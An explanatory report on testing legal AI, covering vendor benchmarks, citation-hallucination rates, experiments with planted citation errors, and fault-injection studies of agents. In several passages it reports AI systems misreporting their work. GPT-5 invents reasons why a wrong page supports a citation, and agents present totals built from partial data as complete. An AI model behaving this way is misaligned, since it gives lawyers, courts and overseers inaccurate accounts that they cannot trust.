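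The products have changed since 2024, but later tests have not directly updated the audit's figures. Vals AI's *Vals Legal AI Report*, published in February 2025, compared Thomson Reuters' CoCounsel, Harvey's assistant and two other products on tasks such as summarising documents and marking up contracts. LexisNexis withdrew its product from the published sections. The *VLAIR* study covered legal research, but it tested products from Alexi, Counsel Stack, Midpage and OpenAI. Drozdov and colleagues tested models with a shared set of search tools, so their scores do not describe any product that a law firm can buy. In August 2026, *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?* (2026) still quoted the audit's figure of about one wrong answer in six as evidence of the problem.

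The error rates also measure different things. Graders in the *VLAIR* study took marks off for incomplete answers as well as wrong ones, so a product that scores 80% for accuracy did not necessarily hallucinate in the other 20% of its answers. An accurate answer can also cite a source that does not support it. To compare today's products with those of 2024, researchers would have to apply the audit's definitions to the current versions.

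### CoCoBench and the link between a claim and its source

*Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026), a position paper from Canadian researchers, argues that graders should check whether the authority offered for each important legal claim supports it in the relevant jurisdiction, on the relevant date and in the relevant kind of court. They should also consider authorities the answer omitted.

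Thomson Reuters uses a similar approach in CoCoBench, its test for legal agents. Each task has a request, supporting documents and a model answer that attorneys drafted and reviewed, according to *Why Legal AI Needs a New Standard* (Alexander, 2026), by the company's director of CoCounsel reliability. More than 100 legal specialists contributed to the tasks. The company had hundreds of tasks in May 2026 and more than 1,000 by June, according to *The Next Phase of Professional AI Is Here* (Hron, 2026).

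Thomson Reuters' earlier *Legal AI Benchmarking* (October 2024) reported CoCounsel's pass rates on single skills: 98.8% for extracting contract data, 96.6% for reviewing documents, 95.6% for searching a database and 90.6% for summarising. A job that needed all four skills would succeed only about 83% of the time if failures were independent. CoCoBench tests longer jobs directly. In one task, the agent receives an antitrust complaint against a client, researches the law on each claim and possible defence, and writes a memo for the client.

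CoCoBench graders assess the finished document and the citation record, which covers what the agent cited, where it found each source and whether the source supports the claim. *When Legal AI Is Evaluated Like Legal Work, the Results Change* (Alexander, 2026) lists five categories of claim. The examples in this table are invented and continue the case of the car that a Georgia repair shop left out in the hail.

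| Category | Invented example |
|---|---|
| Properly supported | The memo states the Georgia rule and cites a Georgia decision that contains it |
| No citation | The memo states the rule correctly but cites nothing |
| Incorrect reasoning | The memo cites a decision that makes careless shops pay, then concludes that careful shops must pay too |
| Fabricated authority | The memo cites a Georgia decision that does not exist |
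| Wrong source | The memo states the rule correctly but cites a real decision about something else |

Alexander considers the last category potentially more dangerous than fabrication, because the case exists and the statement is true, so a quick check finds nothing wrong. CoCoBench also distinguishes misattributions where the cited passage partly supports a reasonable inference from more serious ones where only a different authority supports the claim. The earlier memo that cited a Kansas case for Georgia law would be one of the more serious ones, since only the missing Georgia decisions could establish the point.

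In August 2026 Thomson Reuters reported that experienced attorneys had reviewed CoCounsel's work on 50 complex tasks. The company estimated that the tasks would take a lawyer an average of six hours each, and CoCounsel finished each one in less than eight minutes. The attorneys rated its work on correctness, completeness, readability and overall fitness for use. On nearly 40% of the tasks, they judged its answer stronger than the one an expert had written.

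That is an impressive result for such long tasks, and it suggests that expert reference answers are a poor upper limit. But with only 50 tasks, sampling error alone could put the true figure anywhere from about 26% to 54%. Alexander does not report how often CoCounsel's answer was worse than the expert's and how often the two were equally good. The article also gives no rate for any of the five categories of claim, so readers cannot tell how often CoCounsel cited the wrong source, which the test seems best designed to find.

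Thomson Reuters sells both CoCounsel and the legal databases it searches. The company chose the tasks and published the results, and the author of the antitrust task works for its Practical Law service. Alexander concludes that the leaderboard changes when companies test legal AI this way, but the article contains no scores for competing products. The attorneys' judgements may be fair, but Alexander does not say whether they knew which answer came from CoCounsel. A blind comparison with rival products, run by an outside group, would be much stronger evidence.

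### Comparing agents with paid professionals

The Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, also compares agents with humans, but in other professions. Agents attempt real freelance projects that clients had paid for, and evaluators count how often the result is at least as good as the human professional's. At launch, the best agent met that standard on 2.5% of projects. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3% for its Claude Fable 5.2 model and about 21% for two other leading models.

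The rise shows that agents can now do a substantial share of varied paid work to a professional's standard. Anthropic makes the highest-scoring model and published that score itself, so vendor interest is a concern here too. The index counts ties as successes, while the CoCoBench figure counts only answers that beat the expert's, so comparing the two percentages cannot show whether agents are better at legal work or at freelance projects.

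### The case for expert-graded tests

Expert-graded tests come closer than other benchmarks to measuring the work clients pay professionals for. On LegalBench, a collection of short legal reasoning tasks, the best model scored 88.56% in October 2026, according to Vals AI's *LegalBench Leaderboard and Methodology*. A law firm that saw only that score could easily overestimate how often an agent would finish a full deal memo without a mistake. LAB's criteria record issues that a memo misses, which a citation checker cannot find because it examines only what the memo contains.

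Giving every agent the same private tasks also lets buyers compare agents and follow progress over time. A firm that tries one product on a few of its own files cannot tell whether a competing product would have done better. *Initial Results on Legal Agent Benchmark* (Grupen, Pereyra and Pereyra, 2026) reports that the best model passed 7.1% of LAB's private tasks in May 2026. The best model on Vals AI's version passed 27.1% in November. Changes to the tasks and the harness account for some of that increase, but such a large rise very likely includes real improvement.

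Detailed rubrics also help show where agents struggle. Drozdov and colleagues found that every model did worse on questions that required it to reconcile several authorities, such as conflicting court decisions. Across all models, the pass rate was 20.7% on those questions and 28.4% overall. Questions about whether a rule was still good law were only slightly harder than average. A firm could use results like these to decide which memos need the closest review.

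In LAB's first results, Grupen and colleagues found that agents that checked a draft and then revised it had pass rates 1.5 percentage points higher on average, while those that didn't review their drafts had rates 1.2 points lower. These differences are large given that the best model passes only 7.1% of tasks. But they are correlations, and stronger models may simply revise more often.

Publishing a test lets outsiders find its faults. Harvey released LAB's code and many of its tasks, and two other organisations then ran their own versions. Vals AI found the bug with tracked changes while working on LAB, which led to a fix in Harvey's code. Outsiders cannot do the same for CoCoBench unless Thomson Reuters gives them access to its tasks and grading system.

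### Where the scores can mislead

A good score doesn't show that the agent's tools worked. In LAB, the agent reads files from a prepared folder, and Vals AI turns off internet access. An agent can therefore pass without using a case-law database that ignores a filter or returns only some of the relevant decisions. CoCoBench's citation record is more informative because it covers the sources behind each claim, but it doesn't capture searches that wrongly returned nothing, since these produce no citations.

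In the *VLAIR* study, ChatGPT sometimes reported that it could not find a judgment or law, then answered from what it had learned in training. Graders gave some of these answers partial credit. If an agent did the same without reporting the failed search, a grader who looked only at the conclusion would have no reason to suspect that the search had failed.

Rankings also change with the test's set-up. Claude Fable 5 came first in Artificial Analysis' version of LAB in July, while the newer Claude Fable 5.2 passed 5% of tasks in Vals AI's version in November and ranked 37th of 44 models. The two organisations use different harnesses, judges and instructions, and Vals AI warns that the two sets of results are not comparable. Artificial Analysis also requires the exact filename given in the task, so a sound memo saved under another name would fail. Small gaps on a single leaderboard are also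 weak evidence that one model is better than another. With 120 tasks, a score near 25% has a standard error of about four percentage points, and fewer than four points separate the top five models in Vals AI's version.

Vendors can influence which results buyers see. Vals AI lets companies withdraw their products before publication, and Artificial Lawyer's *Vals Legal AI Research Eval* (2025) reports that at least one major vendor took part in the *VLAIR* study and then kept its results private. If companies tend to withdraw after doing badly, the published scores will make the market look better than it is. Vals AI also discloses that one or more of the participants are its customers. Its blind grading limits favouritism towards particular answers but cannot correct for missing products. Harvey also has a commercial interest, since it sells legal agents and was recently valued at $11 billion,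 as LawNext notes.

Developers can also train models on a public rubric. Grupen and colleagues present this as a benefit because each criterion can serve as a reward during training. The model may become better at legal work in general, or it may mainly learn to write memos that meet LAB's criteria. Private tasks prevent a model from memorising the answers, but they resemble the public tasks in style and subject, so scores on them do not fully show which has happened.

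The tasks may also differ from a particular firm's work. Questions in the *VLAIR* study came with hints, such as an instruction to search federal case law, and nobody could ask a follow-up question. Every participant except ChatGPT did significantly worse on questions involving more than one jurisdiction, though the study had only 14 of those. In Drozdov and colleagues' August results, Claude Opus 5 was fully correct on 77% of health law questions but only 41% of family law questions. Claude Opus 4.8, which scored lower overall, did slightly better than Opus 5 on criminal law. A family law firm that chose Opus 5 by its overall score of 55% would expect too much of it, though the 41% is a rough estimate because the test had only 22 family law questions.

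## Experiments with planted citation errors

Lawyers who mark a memo may overlook an unknown number of bad citations, but researchers who plant the errors know exactly how many there are to find. In two experiments from 2026 that used planted errors, the best AI checkers found nearly every citation to a non-existent or wrong case but missed many wrong page numbers. In one of the experiments, most of the checkers also flagged more correct citations than faulty ones.

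### The steps of checking a citation

A full check has seven steps. In *Who Checks the Citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) studied mistakes in real court filings and then named the first five errors in this table.

| Step | What the checker needs | Error it can find |
|---|---|---|
| Extract the citation | The document | None, but a citation missed here goes unchecked |
| Look up the volume, reporter and first page | A citation database | Non-existent citation |
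| Match the case name | A citation database | Case name mismatch |
| Find the cited page | The opinion, with page numbers | Incorrect pincite |
| Compare the quotation | The text of the opinion | Verbatim misquote |
| Test whether the holding (the rule the court decided) supports the claim | The text and legal judgement | Content misrepresentation |
| Check that the case is still good law | A citator, which tracks how later courts treated a case | Reliance on an overturned case |

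A database lookup can confirm that a citation exists and that the case name matches it. Once the checker has the opinion, it can also compare quotations mechanically, although brackets and ellipses can make a correct quotation look altered. Extracting citations can be difficult too, because lawyers shorten repeat citations to forms such as "Id. at 809", and a program has to work out which case "Id." refers to.

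Checking whether a cited source supports a statement takes judgement. Verma (2026), in *Is this Citation on Point?*, points out that lawyers often argue by analogy, and that two passages can discuss the same legal doctrine but support different statements. Interpreting a citator's warning also takes judgement, because a later court may have overturned a part of the decision that the brief doesn't rely on.

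Verma gives an example from a real filing, which cites *Zubulake v. UBS Warburg LLC*, 217 F.R.D. 309, 322 (S.D.N.Y. 2003), and quotes the court as calling a lawyer's duty to supervise "nondelegable". The case exists and its name and numbers are correct, so looking up the citation reveals no error, but the quoted words do not appear in the opinion.

### How often chatbots invent cases

Before testing any checkers, Liu and colleagues measured how often chatbots invent cases. They collected court filings with AI-invented citations, worked out what prompts could have produced the filings, and gave 92 such prompts to eight ChatGPT models from late 2023 to late 2025. Each model had been the default in the free version of ChatGPT, which people without a lawyer are likely to use. One prompt asks for an objection to a judge's recommendation that a plaintiff pay court fees she says she cannot afford.

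The models produced more than 8,000 case citations. The researchers looked these up in CourtListener and in Westlaw, Thomson Reuters' paid database, and counted a citation as hallucinated if it matched no real case or belonged to a case with a different name. For example, "In re Grand Jury Subpoenas, 995 F.2d 348" looks plausible, but the case at 995 F.2d 348 is *Malcolm v. National Gypsum Co.*

The hallucination rate fell from around 25% for the GPT-3.5 models to 1.23% for a GPT-4o model from mid-2024, then rose to 6.57% for GPT-5.1. That rise is very unlikely to be chance (p = 0.001). The newer models also cited more cases per document and chose less famous cases, which take longer to check. Later courts had cited the typical case in a GPT-3.5 document more than 500 times, compared with as few as 105 times for GPT-4o.

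Even a low rate matters in a long document. If a brief has 40 citations and each has the same independent chance of being invented, the chance that at least one is invented is 39% at the lower rate (1 − (1 − 0.0123)⁴⁰) and 93% at the higher one (1 − (1 − 0.0657)⁴⁰). In practice, invented citations probably cluster in documents on obscure subjects, so more briefs would have none than this calculation implies, and the others would have several each.

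The prompts resemble requests that had already led to invented cases, so ordinary drafting may produce fewer invented cases. But the count excludes real cases cited for claims they do not support. The experiment covers only free default models up to late 2025, so its rates may not apply to current paid models or to agents that search a case-law database.

Models do especially badly when they have to recall citations from memory. In *LegalCiteBench*, Chen, Yin and Zhou (2026) gave 21 models legal scenarios based on 1,000 real court opinions and asked them, without search tools, which cases the court had cited. The best model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, scored 6.8 out of 100. Models lost points for naming real, relevant cases that the court had not cited, so a low score does not mean that every wrong answer was made up. But for 20 of the 21 models, more than 94% of low-scoring answers named a specific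 case or citation instead of expressing uncertainty. When told to say if they were unsure, the models made up fewer citations but did not get more right.

Models scored between 40 and 96 out of 100 when judging a citation or case they were given. The tasks use different scoring, so the gap is not exact, but it gives some reason to expect a model to be more useful for checking citations than for producing them.

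Web search reduces invention but does not ensure that a source supports the claim. In *HALLUHARD*, Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026) asked models to cite a source for every factual claim and had a model judge look up the sources. A claim failed if its source did not exist or did not support its details. On legal questions, web search cut Claude Opus 4.5's failure rate from 44.8% to 33.0%, but GPT-5.2 with extended reasoning did no better with search (35.6%) than without it (33.5%). These rates include all unsupported claims, so they are not comparable with the 6.57% rate for invented cases.

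Fan and colleagues counted bad references and unsupported claims separately for questions about scientific research. With search, GPT-5.2's rate of bad references fell from 28.1% to 6.4%, but 51.6% of its claims still went beyond what the source supported, partly because models often could not open the papers' PDF files. As search makes invented sources rarer, a checker that only confirms that sources exist will catch a smaller share of the errors.

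### Planting errors in real briefs

Liu and colleagues built LePhantomCite, a test of how well AI can check citations, from 1,300 short excerpts. They took 1,000 from 245 briefs that lawyers filed in federal appeals courts between 2012 and 2021, before AI drafting became common, and planted errors in half of those excerpts. In the other 300, a language model had stated the main holding of a real case. The researchers checked these statements against Westlaw and found only 42 correct.

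| Error | Number | How the researchers planted it | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-existent citation | 158 | Combined random numbers with a made-up reporter | 133 S. Ct. 1017 becomes 446 Cal. Rptr. 4th 183 |
| Case name mismatch | 189 | Swapped in the name or citation of another real case | *Cinel v. Connick* becomes *Boone v. Vinson*, with the same citation |
| Incorrect pincite | 177 | Changed the page to an earlier one in the same decision | 830 F.3d at 514 becomes 830 F.3d at 511 |
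| Verbatim misquote | 167 | Replaced one or two words with synonyms | "carve-outs" becomes "exclusions" |
| Content misrepresentation | 416 | Had a model change the stated holding, and added the incorrect model-written holdings | "These rules" becomes "Any private policies" |

If a brief cited the same case several times, the researchers inserted the false name or citation at every mention. Otherwise, a checker could have spotted the error by comparing two mentions without looking anything up.

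Some of the planted errors are more realistic than others. Someone who knows legal abbreviations could spot a made-up reporter without a database, but a chatbot's invented citation often uses a real reporter. Misquotes that only swap synonyms are harder to notice than many real misquotes, such as a quotation that appears nowhere in the cited case. Real filings may also contain several errors in one citation, while LePhantomCite has only one planted error per citation.

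### What the checkers caught

The researchers tested five models with and without tools on 390 of the excerpts. With tools, each model worked as an agent that could look up citations in CourtListener, read opinions and search the web. It kept a list of every citation, quotation and holding, and marked each as correct, hallucinated or pending. It had 30 steps to finish an excerpt. They also tested Claude Opus 4.8 in Claude Code, Anthropic's harness, with access to CourtListener and the web.

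Recall is the share of real errors that a checker finds, and precision is the share of its flags that are real errors.

| Model | Recall without tools | Recall with tools | Precision without tools | Precision with tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 58.2% | 84.4% | 36.9% | 40.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 43.5% | 66.9% | 25.3% | 16.9% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 31.5% | 65.0% | 45.9% | 28.9% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 30.7% | 55.1% | 14.9% | 21.1% |
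| Qwen3-8B | 35.1% | 41.1% | 14.6% | 12.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 in Claude Code | Not tested | 62.8% | Not tested | 76.1% |

Tools helped every model find more errors, but three of the five also became less precise. For every 100 real errors, GPT-5 with tools would find about 84 and raise roughly 120 false alarms. Claude Code would find about 63 and raise roughly 20. Claude Code had the highest F1 score (the harmonic mean of precision and recall) at 68.8%, compared with 55.0% for GPT-5.

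The better choice depends on who is checking. A lawyer about to file a brief may prefer GPT-5, because a false alarm takes some time to rule out, while a missed fabrication can lead to sanctions. A court clerk who screens hundreds of filings may need Claude Code's precision. The comparison doesn't show whether the model or the harness caused the difference, since the researchers did not run GPT-5 in Claude Code or Opus 4.8 in their own harness.

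Recall also varied greatly between types of error:

| Error | GPT-5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Claude Opus 4.8 in Claude Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-existent citation | 100% | 100% | 93.5% |
| Case name mismatch | 100% | 100% | 83.8% |
| Incorrect pincite | 52.8% | 18.9% | 3.6% |
| Verbatim misquote | 95.2% | 78.6% | 71.7% |
| Content misrepresentation | 83.2% | 60.3% | 66.4% |

The printed margin of error for Claude Code's 3.6% on pincites is ±14 points, which looks like a misprint. The 3.6% is probably right, because a much higher figure would not fit with the agent's overall recall of 62.8%.

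More surprisingly, Claude Code missed about one in six name mismatches, which a simple lookup should reveal. When CourtListener did not recognise a citation, the agent often searched for the opinion by its content. Liu and colleagues note that this can confirm what a case says without confirming that the citation leads to it, which may explain some of the misses. A firm could avoid most of them by having ordinary software look up every citation and compare the names before an agent does the remaining checks.

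Many of GPT-5's misses had little to do with law. In 36.7% of them, the agent used up its 30 steps before it had checked the citation. It wasted steps by looking up the same citation more than once in 39.7% of excerpts. Another 30.6% of the misses came from lapses such as stopping early or giving the answer in the wrong format. A higher step limit would probably raise its recall, but full briefs would need far more steps than excerpts. GPT-5 took 15.3 steps on average for excerpts with a median of two citations, and the longest brief that the researchers collected has more than 1,000 citations.

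Some apparent false alarms were real errors by the lawyers who wrote the briefs. GPT-5 found more than ten of these, including a citation to volume 216 of a reporter instead of volume 276. The researchers corrected the answer key after reviewing GPT-5's flags. If other models spotted different mistakes by the lawyers, those would still count as false alarms, so the correction may favour GPT-5 slightly.

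### Real cases missing from free databases

False alarms often came from gaps in CourtListener. It returned no result for 2,854 (about 10%) of the 27,949 distinct citations in the briefs that Liu and colleagues first collected. Most of these citations used a number assigned by Westlaw or its competitor Lexis, such as "2006 WL 644442". CourtListener may hold the same decision without listing it under that number.

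The test excerpts included 132 correct citations of this kind. Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged 65.9% of them as hallucinated, GPT-5 flagged 25.0%, and Claude Code flagged 10.9%. The weaker models seem to have treated a missing record as proof that the case was fake. GPT-5 more often searched other sources. For example, CourtListener had no record of 2006 WL 644442, but GPT-5 found a federal court document that cited the same case under the same number and correctly accepted the citation.

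Suppose a brief contains one fabricated case and five real ones that CourtListener cannot find. A brief with 50 citations would be expected to have about five such real cases. This table applies each checker's rates from the experiment and ignores any other errors or false alarms.

| Checker | Fabricated cases flagged, on average | Real cases flagged, on average |
|---|---|---|
| A program that flags every citation it cannot find | 1 | 5 |
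| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1 | 3.3 |
| GPT-5 | 1 | 1.25 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 in Claude Code | 0.94 | 0.55 |

The simple program catches the fabrication, but five of its six flags are wrong. Even GPT-5 would flag slightly more real cases than fake ones. A lawyer should therefore check another source when a case is marked "not found." A judge who treated that result as proof could wrongly accuse someone of inventing a case.

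Precision would also be lower in ordinary use because most briefs have fewer errors than the test. About one in four citations in LePhantomCite is wrong. If only one in 40 were wrong, and Claude Code caught the same share of errors and wrongly flagged the same share of correct citations, its precision would fall from 76% to about 20%.

Agents cannot check a pincite against a copy of an opinion that lacks page numbers. Of the opinions that the agents retrieved, 19.9% had no usable text or no page numbers. Official page numbers often come from commercial publishers' editions, and free copies may leave them out. In one excerpt, GPT-5 confirmed that two quotations came from *Mohawk Industries v. Carpenter* but could not confirm the page because CourtListener's copy had no page markers. It correctly left the pincite as pending.

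Anyone with a Westlaw or Lexis subscription can usually settle such questions, but people who represent themselves in court seldom have one. Commercial services can charge up to $100 for a single search, and PACER, the U.S. federal courts' records system, charges by the page. Canada has a free database, CanLII, that covers courts in every jurisdiction. One Canadian tribunal said that checking whether a case exists takes only "a simple search on CanLII", but American courts cannot assume that checking is so easy. CanLII doesn't allow automated agents, as Liu and colleagues point out in a blog post, *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?*, so an AI checker could not use it.

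### What free checking tools can do

Free Law Project, the non-profit that runs CourtListener, offers several free tools. Hicks (2026), in *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records*, describes what each one can catch. Citation Lookup takes a user to the case a citation points to, which is enough to expose most fake citations. If someone pastes in a whole paragraph, it looks up only the first citation.

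Software developers can use the project's programming interface to check a whole brief at once. It compares the brief's citations with more than 18 million in CourtListener and flags any it cannot find. A separate connector lets AI assistants look up cases in CourtListener while they work instead of relying on memory. Both tools are limited by gaps in the database.

Neither tool checks whether a case supports a claim. Hicks recommends reading the case carefully for that, and using a commercial citator to find out whether later courts have overturned it. Free Law Project is building a free citator and testing it on examples that more than 80 volunteer legal experts helped label, but it was not ready as of November 2026.

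A citator would address a current weakness of AI-written briefs. Hicks reports that in recent tests by Harvey, even the strongest models sometimes relied on decisions that courts had set aside. The models also conceded points unnecessarily and dropped strong arguments, errors that no citation check would catch.

### Missing the wrong page even with the text supplied

In the version of the experiment described in Liu and colleagues' blog post, GPT-5 caught only 18.2% of wrong pincites. They blame missing page numbers, not the model's ability. Access to page numbers clearly matters, but it cannot be the whole explanation, because in the later results GPT-5 caught 52.8% and Gemini 2.5 Flash only 18.9%, although both could use the same databases.

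To test ability separately, Verma gave each model a paragraph with one citation marked and the text of the cited page, then asked whether the page supported the claim. When a citation didn't specify a page, the model received the whole decision. The citations came from two existing collections, one of court opinions and one of legal briefs. Verma tested 14 model configurations, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

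Verma planted three kinds of error. When an unrelated case replaced the cited one, models caught 93% to 100% of the errors. When the replacement was another case cited nearby in the same opinion, they caught 74% to 93%. When Verma changed only the page number, models caught 37% to 61% in court opinions and 52% to 83% in briefs.

In one test, a court opinion quotes another decision as saying that courts must analyse statements "in context". The quote is on page 364 of that decision, but Verma changed the page number in the citation to 371, where the decision discusses competition between casinos in Atlantic City. GPT-5 accepted the citation and claimed that the page "explicitly says" something similar. It invented a justification like this for about two-thirds of the wrong page numbers it missed. A lawyer who read only the explanation would probably find it convincing.

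Many of these mistakes can be caught without legal judgement. In 92% of the cases where GPT-5 wrongly accepted the page cited for a quotation, the quoted words were not on that page. Ordinary software could search the page for those words, and a person could then review any mismatch caused by brackets or scanning errors.

Verma also tried stricter instructions, telling models to look for the quoted words and not to accept a page just because it was on the right topic. With these instructions, every model caught more wrong pages but also rejected more correct citations. On court opinions, GPT-5.4 with extended reasoning caught 73.2% of wrong pages, up from 59.8%, and wrongly rejected 19.5% of correct citations, up from 13.1%.

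Verma concludes that the instructions made models more suspicious in general but not more selective. This understates the improvement in Claude Opus 4.6. With the instructions, it caught 15 percentage points more of the wrong pages in court opinions, while its false alarms rose by only one point. It still missed nearly half of the wrong pages.

The true results may be somewhat better than these figures suggest, because a changed page sometimes still supports the claim, and a model that correctly accepted such a page would have been marked as missing an error. Three legal analysts checked a sample of 23 citations from each collection, and their judgements matched Verma's labels 88% of the time for court opinions and 84% for briefs. That is far too little disagreement to explain error rates of 40% or more.

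Stronger models have come out since both experiments, and they may well catch more wrong pages, but Verma's results suggest that this should be tested rather than assumed. GPT-5.4 without extended reasoning did worse on wrong pages than the older GPT-5, and Claude Opus 4.6 caught fewer than the smaller Claude Sonnet 4.6.

### Correct answers with unsupported citations

Planted errors measure how well a checker works, but not how often an agent's own citations support its answers. Yuan and Wang (2026) studied the latter in *L-MARS* by checking the citations behind answers to 100 bar exam questions. L-MARS is a legal research system in which one agent searches the web, another decides whether the results are good enough to stop searching, and a third writes the answer.

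The researchers compared L-MARS, which runs on GPT-5.4-mini, with the same model answering without search and after a single search. They also tested a version of L-MARS that tried to replace broken links. A second model split each answer into claims and checked each one against its cited source.

| System | Correct answers | Claims fully supported by their source | Claims with no citation |
|---|---|---|---|
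| No search | 74% | 0% | 98.9% |
| One search | 71% | 10.9% | 34.3% |
| L-MARS | 76% | 23.7% | 13.2% |
| L-MARS with link repair | 69% | 23.4% | 36.6% |

The differences in accuracy are small enough to be due to chance, so someone who compared only the answers would have seen almost no reason to prefer L-MARS. Citation support differed much more. The share of claims that were supported was more than twice as large for L-MARS as for the single search. Even so, only 27% of the claims for which L-MARS cited a source were fully supported.

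Bar exam questions mostly test settled rules, which a model may know without searching, so Yuan and Wang also wrote 50 questions about recent legal changes. GPT-5.4-mini answered 90% of these correctly whether it received the results of one search before writing or used its own built-in web search. But its citation F1 was 0.75 with the supplied results and 0.22 with the built-in search. This score combines how often cited sources support a claim with the share of all claims that have such support. With the built-in search, most citations led to pages that did not support the claim.

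Repairing links did little to improve support. It reduced the share of claims with an unreachable source from 2.4% to 0.9%, but the share with no citation rose sharply because the system often dropped a citation when it could not find a replacement.

The labels are uncertain. A human reviewer rechecked 65 claims without seeing the model's verdicts, and agreement with the model was below the minimum Yuan and Wang had set in advance. They therefore treat the results as a comparison between systems, not as exact rates.

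Much of the disagreement was about whether a web page could be opened. The model judge had reached 20 links, but 15 of them did not work for the human reviewer. The reviewer could open 15 links, 10 of which the judge had labelled unreachable. This may be partly because pages changed or disappeared between the two checks, but Yuan and Wang also point to differences in how the judge and the reviewer connected to the web and in what each counted as unreachable. A lawyer may likewise be unable to open a page that the agent read. If the agent saved a copy of each page as it read, the lawyer could still check the claim against the same text.

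## Experiments that make tools fail on purpose

A citation checker examines only the finished document. To learn how agents react when a search or another tool goes wrong during a task, researchers make tools fail on purpose in a controlled way, a method called fault injection. In these experiments, agents noticed most faults that came with an error message but missed many that came without one.

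### How fault injection works

The experimenter puts software called a wrapper between the agent and its tools. It passes each call to the real tool and returns the real response until it reaches the call chosen for the fault. Suppose an agent searches for Georgia decisions on hail damage and the database finds eight. The wrapper could return a timeout error, or it could return four of the eight with no sign that any are missing.

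The experimenter also decides when the fault occurs and how long it lasts. The agent can get past a temporary fault by trying again, but a permanent one forces it to find another route or report that it cannot finish. If the agent never calls the affected tool, the fault doesn't occur, and Kraishan excluded 226 of 1,920 runs for this reason.

The records behind the tool should match what they would have been without the fault. If an agent books a flight and the wrapper reports the wrong price, the booking system should still hold the correct booking. Kraishan and *Outcome Monitors* (Panthi and Abdelfattah, 2026) follow this rule so that only the agent's own choices can damage the records. *AgentCheck* (2026) describes a stricter method that also holds every other tool response constant.

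Finally, the experimenter compares the results with fault-free runs, because an agent that fails after a timeout might have failed anyway.

### What agents did after a single fault

Kraishan took 24 tasks from the Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard, a benchmark of simulated services such as travel booking, share trading and file storage. The six models were Claude Haiku 4.5, DeepSeek and Qwen3, each in an ordinary version and a reasoning version, which deliberates before it acts. Each run had either no fault or one of four:

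- a timeout;
- a tool that was no longer available;
- a renamed parameter, which made the tool reject the call;
- a corrupted result, in which the wrapper changed a number by 20% to 60%, dropped an item from a list or replaced a field.

The first three were loud failures, and the corrupted result was a silent one.

Kraishan measured four outcomes separately. An agent counted as noticing the fault if it treated the result as a problem in its next message, and as changing its plan if its next action differed from the one that had failed. It counted as recovering if the simulated services ended in the same state as in a fault-free run by the same model, and as repeating itself if it called the same tool at least three times in a row. An agent that never noticed a fault needs better checks on its results, while one that noticed but got stuck may need another tool or a person's help.

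| Fault | Noticed a problem | Recovered | Repeated the same tool | Extra steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26.8% | 63.3% | Not measured | 0.0 |
| Timeout | 91.6% | 59.6% | 21.4% | 0.5 |
| Missing tool | 91.2% | 39.9% | 12.5% | 1.5 |
| Renamed parameter | 91.2% | 59.2% | 17.6% | 1.9 |
| Corrupted result | 58.8% | 60.4% | 22.2% | 0.6 |

Agents noticed 91.3% of the loud failures and 58.8% of the silent ones. A model judged whether an agent had noticed, and it agreed with a human on 86% of the runs that both marked.

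Agents also reported a problem in 26.8% of runs where the call had worked (first row). They probably reported some of the corrupted results without detecting the corruption, too. If they reported a problem at the same rate when they missed the corruption, they detected only about 44% of the silent failures ((58.8 − 26.8) / (100 − 26.8)) and about 88% of the loud ones.

The recovery figures need a similar comparison, because the model's random choices can lead to different actions even when no tool fails. Two fault-free runs of the same model on the same task matched only 63.3% of the time. After a timeout, the services matched the fault-free run 59.6% of the time, so the timeout lowered the figure by about four points rather than 40, and even that difference could be chance. Only the missing tool clearly reduced recovery. The 63.3% has a 95% interval of 53% to 73%, so the study could easily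 have missed smaller harms.

Corrupted results look almost harmless on this measure, but the measure covers only what the agent changed in the simulated services. An agent that reads a wrong figure and repeats it to the user changes nothing in those services. A legal research agent's main product is its memo, so this kind of test could record a full recovery even though the memo was wrong.

Agents recovered about as often when they noticed a fault (55.6% of runs) as when they didn't (55.7%), but this comparison mixes different types of fault. When Kraishan compared runs with the same type of fault, agents recovered somewhat more often if they noticed it, though part of this link reflected differences between the models.

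The reasoning versions noticed faults 9.3 percentage points less often than the ordinary versions, changed their next action 10.4 points more often and recovered about equally often. Kraishan suggests that deliberation helps models more with thinking of another action than with checking a result. The differences could also come from the scoring, because a model that noticed a fault but didn't mention it counted as having missed it, and a model that accepted a wrong result and moved on to the next step counted as having changed its action. Three pairs of models are also too few to show that reasoning models in general are worse at noticing faults.

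### How partial data leads to made-up answers

*When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* judges the agent's final answer instead of its reaction to the fault. In one run, an agent had to add up revenue, but the tool returned only half of the rows. The agent reported $32,000 as the total for all rows, when the correct total was $48,750.

Across 2,100 runs with faults, four agents stated a wrong or unsupported answer as fact in 38.3% of the runs where they received partial data, compared with 15.3% of the runs where the system denied them permission. After a denial, they usually reported that the data was unavailable or gave no answer. DeepSeek-V4, which made up the fewest answers overall, still did so in 27.2% of its runs with partial data.

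To test whether the content of the tool's response caused this, the researchers changed only the response and kept the task, tool and timing the same. Agents made up answers in 35.2% of runs when the tool returned partial data, 19.8% when it returned an empty result, and 16.0% when it returned a message that the data was unavailable. The agents seem to have accepted partial data because it looked complete, and they seldom called the tool again to check.

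The same experiment gives a reason to doubt that reasoning makes agents less careful. When the researchers stopped the agents from reasoning in writing before each action, the agents lost their main opportunity to question a result before using it, and the share of made-up answers rose from 17.3% to 25.6%.

### Why other tests make agents look robust

Other experiments suggest that agents handle tool faults well. Most of the agents that Rabanser and colleagues tested lost little accuracy on GAIA when tools failed. *AgentFaultBench* (Gupta, 2026) tested agents on GitLab, a platform for managing software projects. GPT-6.1 Sol and a Claude model completed every recoverable case that had a result.

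Most of the faults in both tests produced visible errors. Gupta's agents mainly met rate limits, server errors and lost permissions. The surrounding software also recorded which changes had gone through and prevented duplicates, and the prompt gave the agents the exact text to write. These results therefore fit Kraishan's finding that agents notice most loud failures.

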